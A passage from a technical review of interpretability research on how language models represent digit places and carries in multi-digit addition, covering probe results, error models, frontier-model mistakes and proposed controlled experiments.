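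The clusters are expected, because the last embedding determines the next digit. The paths are more interesting, since the model could have discarded the raw sum and the carry once it had the digit. Distances between the full embeddings gave the same order, so the paths are not just a product of the two-dimensional plot. Linear probes predicted the last digit of the raw sum with 98.6 percent accuracy and the incoming carry with 96.8 percent. Before layer 24 of 36, probes could barely predict the raw sum or the answer digit, but accuracy rose suddenly at that layer.

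#### Errors near a whole number

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In the example, the last two digits of the three numbers add up to 23+92+36=151, or 1.51 hundreds. The whole part, 1, is the carry into the hundreds column. They call the full value the carry potential:

$$\Phi = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_j}{10^j}, \qquad c = \lfloor \Phi \rfloor$$

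Here $r_j$ is the raw sum $j$ columns to the right, and $c$ is the incoming carry. If the third number is 184 instead of 136, the potential is 1.99. The carry is still 1, but a slight overestimate of the potential would make it 2, and the model would write 7 instead of 6 as the first digit of the answer, 699.

To predict how often this happens, the researchers assume that the model's estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\delta$ is the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point, the probability of a wrong carry is

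$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The best fit for Qwen3-4B was $\sigma \approx 0.05$. This predicts an error 42 percent of the time at a potential of 1.99, 2 percent at 1.90 and almost never at 1.51. The real errors also peaked near whole numbers. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, which use single-digit tokens too, showed the same pattern. In Qwen3-4B, the fitted $\sigma$ rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five.

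The formula predicts where errors occur better than it predicts how many there are. If potentials are spread evenly, it implies that about 4 percent of digits are wrong, but the model got about 14 percent wrong on sums of this kind.

#### Reading a carry and changing it

Wen and colleagues could change the digit by pushing the embedding along a path towards the next cluster. Wrong answers near a boundary needed a smaller push than correct ones. However, a change in the last layer provides little evidence about how the model calculates the carry.

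A correction experiment is more useful for finding the source of the errors. One probe estimated the raw sum and another the carry potential, and a program replaced any of the model's digits that did not fit the two estimates. This raised accuracy per digit from 86.3 to 89.6 percent. In a stricter version that tolerated no uncertainty in the carry, accuracy was 86.7 percent with both estimates, 90.5 percent when the researchers supplied the true raw sum, and 96.0 percent when they supplied the true carry. The larger gain from the true carry shows that the carry was less reliable than the raw sum.

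In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested whether carries could be changed as well as read, using versions of Olmo 3 7B from different stages of training. Probes could read carries from all the versions they were tested on. Dalton then tried to change the carry into one column, using pairs of problems in which this should alter only one digit of the answer. With a method that learns which part of an embedding to exchange, 1.6 percent of the answers matched the prediction after supervised fine-tuning, and 12.5 percent did in the final model, which had also had reinforcement learning. Copying whole embeddings over a short stretch of text never gave the predicted answer in 64 pairs.

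The model may still use its carry information despite these failures. It may spread the carry over many positions, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places. But the failures mean that being able to read a carry from a model is not enough to establish how it adds. Dalton makes the same criticism of earlier work on digit neurons, where the output digits changed but the carries did not change with them.

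The small multiplication model that stored carries in the slots created by spaces passed a test of this kind. Satariyan and colleagues argue that this does not contradict the results for large models, because the training data for those models never forced them to carry systematically.

### Long sums in frontier models

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of digit places and carries in the mistakes of leading commercial models. They asked the models to add two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and write only the answer, with 100 problems at each length. Accuracy fell well below 100 percent for every model that did not run code, and most made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually calculated the sum with a short program.

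Two kinds of mistake accounted for more than half of each model's errors. In a misalignment error, the model adds digits from different places, as if one number had shifted. For 555555+123456, the correct answer is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550+123456=5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a shifted sum like this. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column totals 9, or fails to carry when it totals 10.

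| Model | Errors of these two kinds | Digits per token | Most common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

#### Misaligned tokens

The most common shift was exactly one token in all five models for which the table gives a value. This suggests that the models match tokens rather than individual digits and sometimes use a neighbouring token by mistake.

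Accuracy also rose and fell with the length of the numbers, and GPT-5 was clearly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer, like those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, groups digits in threes from the left, so a ten-digit number ends with a token for a single digit. The two operands always had the same length, so their tokens covered the same places. The short final token must therefore cause difficulty even when both numbers have one.

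Earlier, in 2024, Singh and Strouse found that GPT-4 added more accurately when separators forced its tokenizer to group digits from the right. Its errors depended more on a digit's position in the answer than on the problem's difficulty.

Single-digit tokens do not clearly solve the problem, though, since models that used them tended to make more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help with alignment, but that mixing token lengths cancels part of the benefit.

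#### Close carries

The close carry errors fit the carry potential well. The potential for the next column is between 0.9 and 1 if a column totals 9, and between 1 and 1.1 if it totals 10. These are the values closest to a whole number, where Wen and colleagues found the most errors in smaller models. One study looked only at answers and the other at embeddings, so their agreement supports the idea that models estimate carries imprecisely.

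About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries. Bie and colleagues asked whether a model has the same chance $p$ of failing at each one, independently of the others. If so, it gets through $n$ close carries without an error with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1 percent and a problem has 15 close carries, which is typical of a 75-digit sum, the model would succeed 86 percent of the time. They tested this on problems with exactly 15 close carries by counting how many each model got right before its first error. The counts were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models did better than predicted at the last close carry. Small independent risks would explain why a model can add short numbers almost perfectly and still fail on long ones.

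#### Newer models and edited weights

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones calculate better. *LLM Mental Math* reports a small informal check from June 2026 in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each solved all 35 multiplication problems, with factors of up to nine digits. No model tested in May 2025 had solved the hardest of these problems. Multiplication at this length involves many carries, so the accuracy figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 no longer describe the best models. The check does not cover additions of 50 or 100 digits, and it does not show whether the newer models represent places or carries differently.

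Even a small pretrained model can add long numbers if its weights contain a suitable procedure. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The new components measure the length of the operands and use it to adjust the rotation of their attention queries, so that each query finds the two digits in the right digit place. In all ten sessions, the edited models solved every test problem from 1 to 30 digits, although the agent could run them only on numbers of up to 12 digits. The unedited 1.5-billion-parameter model became less accurate as the numbers got longer, and so did a version trained on the agent's practice material.

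The written procedure handles digit places more completely than carries. If the digits in a column add up to 9, an incoming carry passes to the next column, and the edited models can follow a chain of such columns for only a limited distance. A run of five to eight can exceed the limit, depending on the session. A run of five has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting at any given column of a random sum, so a test of 3,000 random problems would usually contain none.

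## What limits the generality of these findings

Song and Zhong average embeddings only by position and by sequence. Some ways of encoding a number don't show up in either average, and the smoothness measure can distort the patterns that do appear.

### Codes that average to zero

Take the numbers 91 and 19, and a feature whose value is 1 at a high digit and −1 at a low one:

| | Tens position | Units position | Sequence mean |
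|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 19 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Position mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every mean is zero, so the position and context components are zero too. The interaction component is the whole table, and it contains all the information that distinguishes the two numbers.

Random digits come close to this case. Suppose each embedding at layer 0 is a token embedding plus a position vector, and each problem has 20 random operand digits. Over many problems, the average digit embedding is the same at every position, so the digits add nothing to the differences between positions. The average within a problem varies a little from one problem to the next, which puts 5 percent of the variation between digits into the context component. The other 95 percent is in the interaction component.

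Such a code is also useful deeper in the network, where one embedding may have to represent several digits. When each digit has its own embedding, a vector for the digit plus a vector for its place is enough. But if an attention head adds up the embeddings of both digits of 38, the sum is the same as for 83, because both contain the vectors for 3, 8, tens and units. To distinguish the two numbers in one embedding, the model needs an interaction between digit and place, meaning that its vector for "3 in the tens" differs from the sum of the vectors for "3" and "tens".

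Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, describe an LSTM that solves a similar problem by multiplication. It was trained to repeat English words, so it has to distinguish "gum" from "mug". Each speech sound has its own vector in the network's memory, which is scaled and rotated according to the sound's position in the word. To test this account, the researchers edited the memory of one word to replace a single sound and checked whether the network then produced the intended new word. Edits that scaled and rotated the vector worked better than edits that only scaled it, and better than a method that assumes a separate set of directions for each position.

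Averaging can hide a multiplicative code. Suppose a model represents a high digit as 1 and a low digit as −1, then multiplies by 3 at the first position and by 1 at the second. The absolute value always reveals the position, but the average is zero at both positions if high and low digits are equally common. We don't know whether transformers use such a code for digits. Unlike an LSTM, a transformer doesn't have to fit a whole word into one memory.

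Song and Zhong acknowledge that the interaction component is "not negligible" and contains information about specific tokens. They leave a nonlinear decomposition to future work.

### When separate components are enough

A model can sometimes keep two kinds of information in separate directions without losing anything. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, worked out when this is possible and tested their account on small transformers. Their training data came from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, every process produced a symbol, and the five symbols together formed one of 432 tokens. Nothing in the data indicated that a token had five parts.

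To predict the next token, the model has to keep track of the state of each process. The state of process $n$ takes $d_n = 3$ numbers, one of which follows from the others. Tracking all combinations of states jointly, or each process separately, requires

$$\prod_{n=1}^{5} d_n - 1 = 3^5 - 1 = 242 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{5} (d_n - 1) = 10$$

dimensions. Separate tracking loses nothing if the processes are conditionally independent, which means that once the token is known, the model can update its estimate for each process without consulting the others. In that case, the trained model needed only 11 dimensions to account for 95 percent of the variation in its embeddings. Joint tracking would have needed 135. Larger models with 480 entries per embedding, which had room for the joint version, gave similar results.

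The researchers then broke the independence by replacing some tokens with random ones. A replaced token is wrong about all five processes, so a token that looks implausible for one process is also less trustworthy for the other four. A model that tracks each process separately cannot use this information. The models still compressed their embeddings to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At high noise levels, they later expanded into more dimensions, which improved their predictions. The abstract of the conference version of *Transformers learn factored representations* emphasizes this expansion, while the preprint emphasizes the early preference for separate directions. A measurement taken early in training could make a model's parts look more separate than they will be later.

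This may explain why separating position from content works better for text than for addition. A passage about chess can start anywhere in a window of text, so its position is a poor guide to its topic. When addition problems vary in length, a model that kept position and content strictly separate would lose each digit's place value. If the numbers are zero-padded to a fixed width, separation should again lose nothing. This explanation is inferred from synthetic data about hidden states, which differ from averages over positions, and nobody has tested it on addition models.

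### How the smoothness measure distorts the comparison

#### Weak components count as much as strong ones

The Gram matrix contains cosines, so it ignores the length of each position component. This can create a break where the components change evenly. For example, if four positions have the components $3v, v, -v, -3v$, where $v$ has length 1, each step is the same size. Dividing each component by its length gives $v, v, -v, -v$, which has a jump in the middle. The share of the two lowest frequencies falls from 99 percent for the raw inner products to 73 percent for the cosines.

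The direction of a very small component may also be mostly noise. An average over 6,400 sequences has a random error of about one eightieth of the spread between sequences. If the true position component is smaller than that, its row in the Gram matrix will look erratic even though it hardly affects the embeddings. Song and Zhong left the last layer out of their analysis because its position component is usually insignificant. In GPT-2, the component's relative norm on web pages was 0.98 in the middle layers and 0.08 after the last. Song and Zhong don't give relative norms for the addition models, so we can't tell whether the breaks are in a large part of the embeddings or a negligible one.

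#### Unequal lengths mix up position and sequence

The position and context components separate cleanly only if every sequence has a token at every position. Suppose one sequence has two positions and another has three, and the values never change within a sequence:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sequence | 1 | 1 | – |
| Long sequence | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Position mean | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

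The position mean jumps at position 3 because only the long sequence reaches it. The squared effects also no longer sum to the total squared deviation, which is 10.8 around the overall mean of 2.8. The differences between sequences account for all 10.8, but the position means appear to account for another 1.8.

Statisticians call such data unbalanced. *Testable Hypotheses for Unbalanced Neuroimaging Data* (2016) explains that the effects then overlap, so their sums of squares no longer add up to the total. Correction methods are meant to credit each factor only with the variation it alone explains. But *Unbalanced 2 x 2 Factorial Designs and the Interaction Effect* (2015) describes unbalanced data and interactions as "a troublesome combination", and addition problems are likely to have strong interactions.

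Padding short problems to a fixed length restores the balance, but the averages then include the padding tokens. A position near the end of the window may hold padding in most problems and an answer digit in the rest. It is cleaner to compute the components separately for each layout, for example using only problems with two seven-digit operands.

#### Ten waves cover different distances

The low-frequency share uses the ten lowest frequencies in each direction, whatever the length of the window. The tenth-lowest frequency has nine half-cycles, so each half-cycle spans one ninth of the window. The table assumes that Song and Zhong used the full window of the Shakespeare model.

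| Model | Positions | Share of coefficients counted as low-frequency | Shortest half-cycle | Low-frequency share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition model | 33 | 9% | 3.7 tokens | about 50% |
| NanoGPT on Shakespeare | 128 | 0.6% | 14 tokens | 84% |
| GPT-2 | 512 | 0.04% | 57 tokens | 99% |

The 50 and 99 percent figures are not directly comparable, because a pattern that changes every 20 tokens counts as high-frequency in GPT-2 but low-frequency in the addition model. The fixed cutoff therefore understates the contrast between the two models. In GPT-2, the three slowest waves in each direction already give 95 percent, so using all ten adds little.

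Normalization and unequal window lengths might explain part of the finding, because both can add breaks. The cutoff cannot account for it. A fair comparison would measure a language model and an addition model in windows of the same length, with and without normalization.

### One small experiment

Song and Zhong's addition experiments used small models and a narrow range of short numbers. Models may fail on longer numbers for other reasons. Subtraction and multiplication have answers of different widths, so their position components could look different.

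Chance in training is a more immediate concern, because Song and Zhong do not report how much their results vary between runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models from hundreds of random seeds on reversed addition, with markers to help match the digits. They trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that generalized well and a group that did poorly, although only the seed differed. The split remained when the researchers scored the models by loss instead of by completely correct answers. Single-layer models never generalized, however wide they were, even though they were perfect at the trained lengths.

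*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports similar instability for much longer numbers. Some models reached near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit additions, but the results varied widely across ten runs. Performance also varied considerably among another 15 models, one for each combination of three sets of starting weights and five orderings of the training data.

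Single runs are hard to interpret because the same format can succeed in one run and fail in another. If two formats each succeed in half of all runs, one run of each will produce one success and one failure half the time. With five runs of each, the chance that all runs of one format succeed and all runs of the other fail is only 1 in 512.

The choice of seed might also explain why Song and Zhong's rotary model did better than the absolute one on four-digit problems. The choice of test problems can't explain the 29-percentage-point lead, because the sampling error with 1,000 problems is only about three points. The evidence for the breaks is stronger, since they appeared in both models and across their layers.

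### Does the pattern cause the failure?

A causal test has to change the position component and check whether the model's accuracy changes. Dong and colleagues did this for language models that fail on long texts. Their main test case was the TinyLlama variant without position encoding, which they had trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Beyond that length, the average embedding at each position changed abruptly and no longer resembled any of the averages within the trained range. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose from about 12 to more than 1,000, so the model could hardly predict text.

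So far this was only a correlation. The researchers then replaced the unfamiliar averages with familiar ones. They took the averages $p_t$ from within the trained range and stretched them over a longer text by linear interpolation. When they stretched them twofold, for example, token 1,001 received the average that normally belongs to token 503. At the fourth layer, they changed each embedding $h_t$ to

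$$\hat{h}_t = h_t - p_t + \alpha\,\hat{p}_t$$

where $\hat{p}_t$ is the stretched average and $\alpha$ adjusts its strength. The first four tokens stayed as they were, and the model had no further training. The table shows the perplexity on books:

| Length of text | No change | Stretched twofold, $\alpha=1.1$ | Stretched fivefold, $\alpha=1.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 11.92 | 13.54 | 28.15 |
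| 4,000 tokens | over 1,000 | 15.58 | 47.65 |
| 6,000 tokens | over 1,000 | – | 49.79 |
| 8,000 tokens | over 1,000 | – | 73.79 |

The edit did not directly change the part of each embedding that is specific to the text, $h_t - p_t$. Because changing only the average restored most of the model's ability, the unfamiliar averages must have contributed to the failure. The edit made predictions on texts of the original length slightly worse with the twofold stretch and much worse with the fivefold one. It also worked on a second model trained from scratch, where perplexity at 8,000 tokens fell from 1,078.5 to 44.2.

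The evidence for widely used models is weaker, because Dong and colleagues did not try the edit on them and only compared the averages within and beyond the trained range. For Yi-9B, the similarity between the two averages was 0.24, and perplexity at twice the trained length was 14 times higher than normal. In the model they trained from scratch, the averages changed less, with a similarity of 0.71, but perplexity rose 30-fold. The size of the change in the averages therefore does not predict how much perplexity rises.

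A pattern can be easy to read without being important to the model. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* measured how much attention in Llama 3.2 1B depends on absolute position beyond what the distance between tokens explains. Deleting the direction that best predicts position reduced this effect by only 3 percent, while switching off 52 randomly chosen heads reduced it by 17 percent. This comparison somewhat understates the direction's importance, because the paper attributes 82 percent of the effect in this model to the causal mask and 18 percent to the embeddings. Still, the direction accounted for only a small part of the embeddings' contribution. Number embeddings can be just as misleading, since some have strong Fourier peaks even though the numbers' last digits can't be read from them.

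Dong and colleagues' result doesn't show that smoothness matters for addition. Their models failed because texts were too long for the context window, whereas Song and Zhong's failed on problems that fitted easily within it. Stretching also relies on smoothness, because a vector halfway between two neighbours is useful only if the neighbours are similar. In an addition model, a vector halfway between those for a digit and a plus sign might not correspond to anything the model has learned.

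An equivalent edit for addition would have to match tokens by role. While the model works on 12+34, one could replace the average embedding at each units digit with the average for a units digit in five-digit problems, and do the same for the tens digits and the symbols. If accuracy rose, unfamiliar position information would be part of the cause of the model's errors. As a control, one could insert the averages for the wrong places, which should not improve accuracy.

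### An experiment to separate format, task and length

Song and Zhong's comparison of text with addition changes the format, the task and the range of lengths all at once. A controlled experiment would vary each of them separately while keeping the architecture, window and number of training steps the same:

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Format | plain or reversed output, each with and without zero-padding |
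| Task | addition, addition without carrying, or copying the first operand |
| Training lengths | 5 to 10 digits, or 1 to 10 digits |

This gives 24 combinations, which would require 240 models with ten seeds each. Song and Zhong's addition models each took less than an hour to train, mainly on consumer graphics cards, so one such card could train all 240 in about ten days. Within each combination, the data should stay fixed, as in Cai and colleagues' experiments, so that the runs differ only in their starting weights. The results should show each run individually, because an average of successes and failures may describe none of the models.

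The three tasks can use identical prompts, so the position components can be compared over the prompt alone. If copying produces the same breaks as addition, the format is enough to explain them. Breaks that appear only when the model has to carry would suggest that the task causes them. If models trained on one to ten digits add short numbers correctly despite having broken position components, the breaks do not prevent this.

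Computing the components from one layout at a time, and reporting their lengths alongside the cosines, would avoid the measurement problems. The interaction component needs a separate analysis, which could use the method of Shai and colleagues, who varied one hidden process while holding the other four fixed. For arithmetic, one could change only the tens digit of the first operand, centre the resulting embeddings, repeat this for many settings of the other digits, and find the directions along which the embeddings vary most. These directions would show how the model represents the tens digit, even if the digit's average effect over all problems is zero.

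Comparing seeds would also be useful, because runs with the same format, task and training lengths will probably differ in how well they handle new lengths. If smoothness matters, the runs with smoother position components should do better. The edit by role could then test the cause directly by inserting averages from familiar lengths into the runs that fail.
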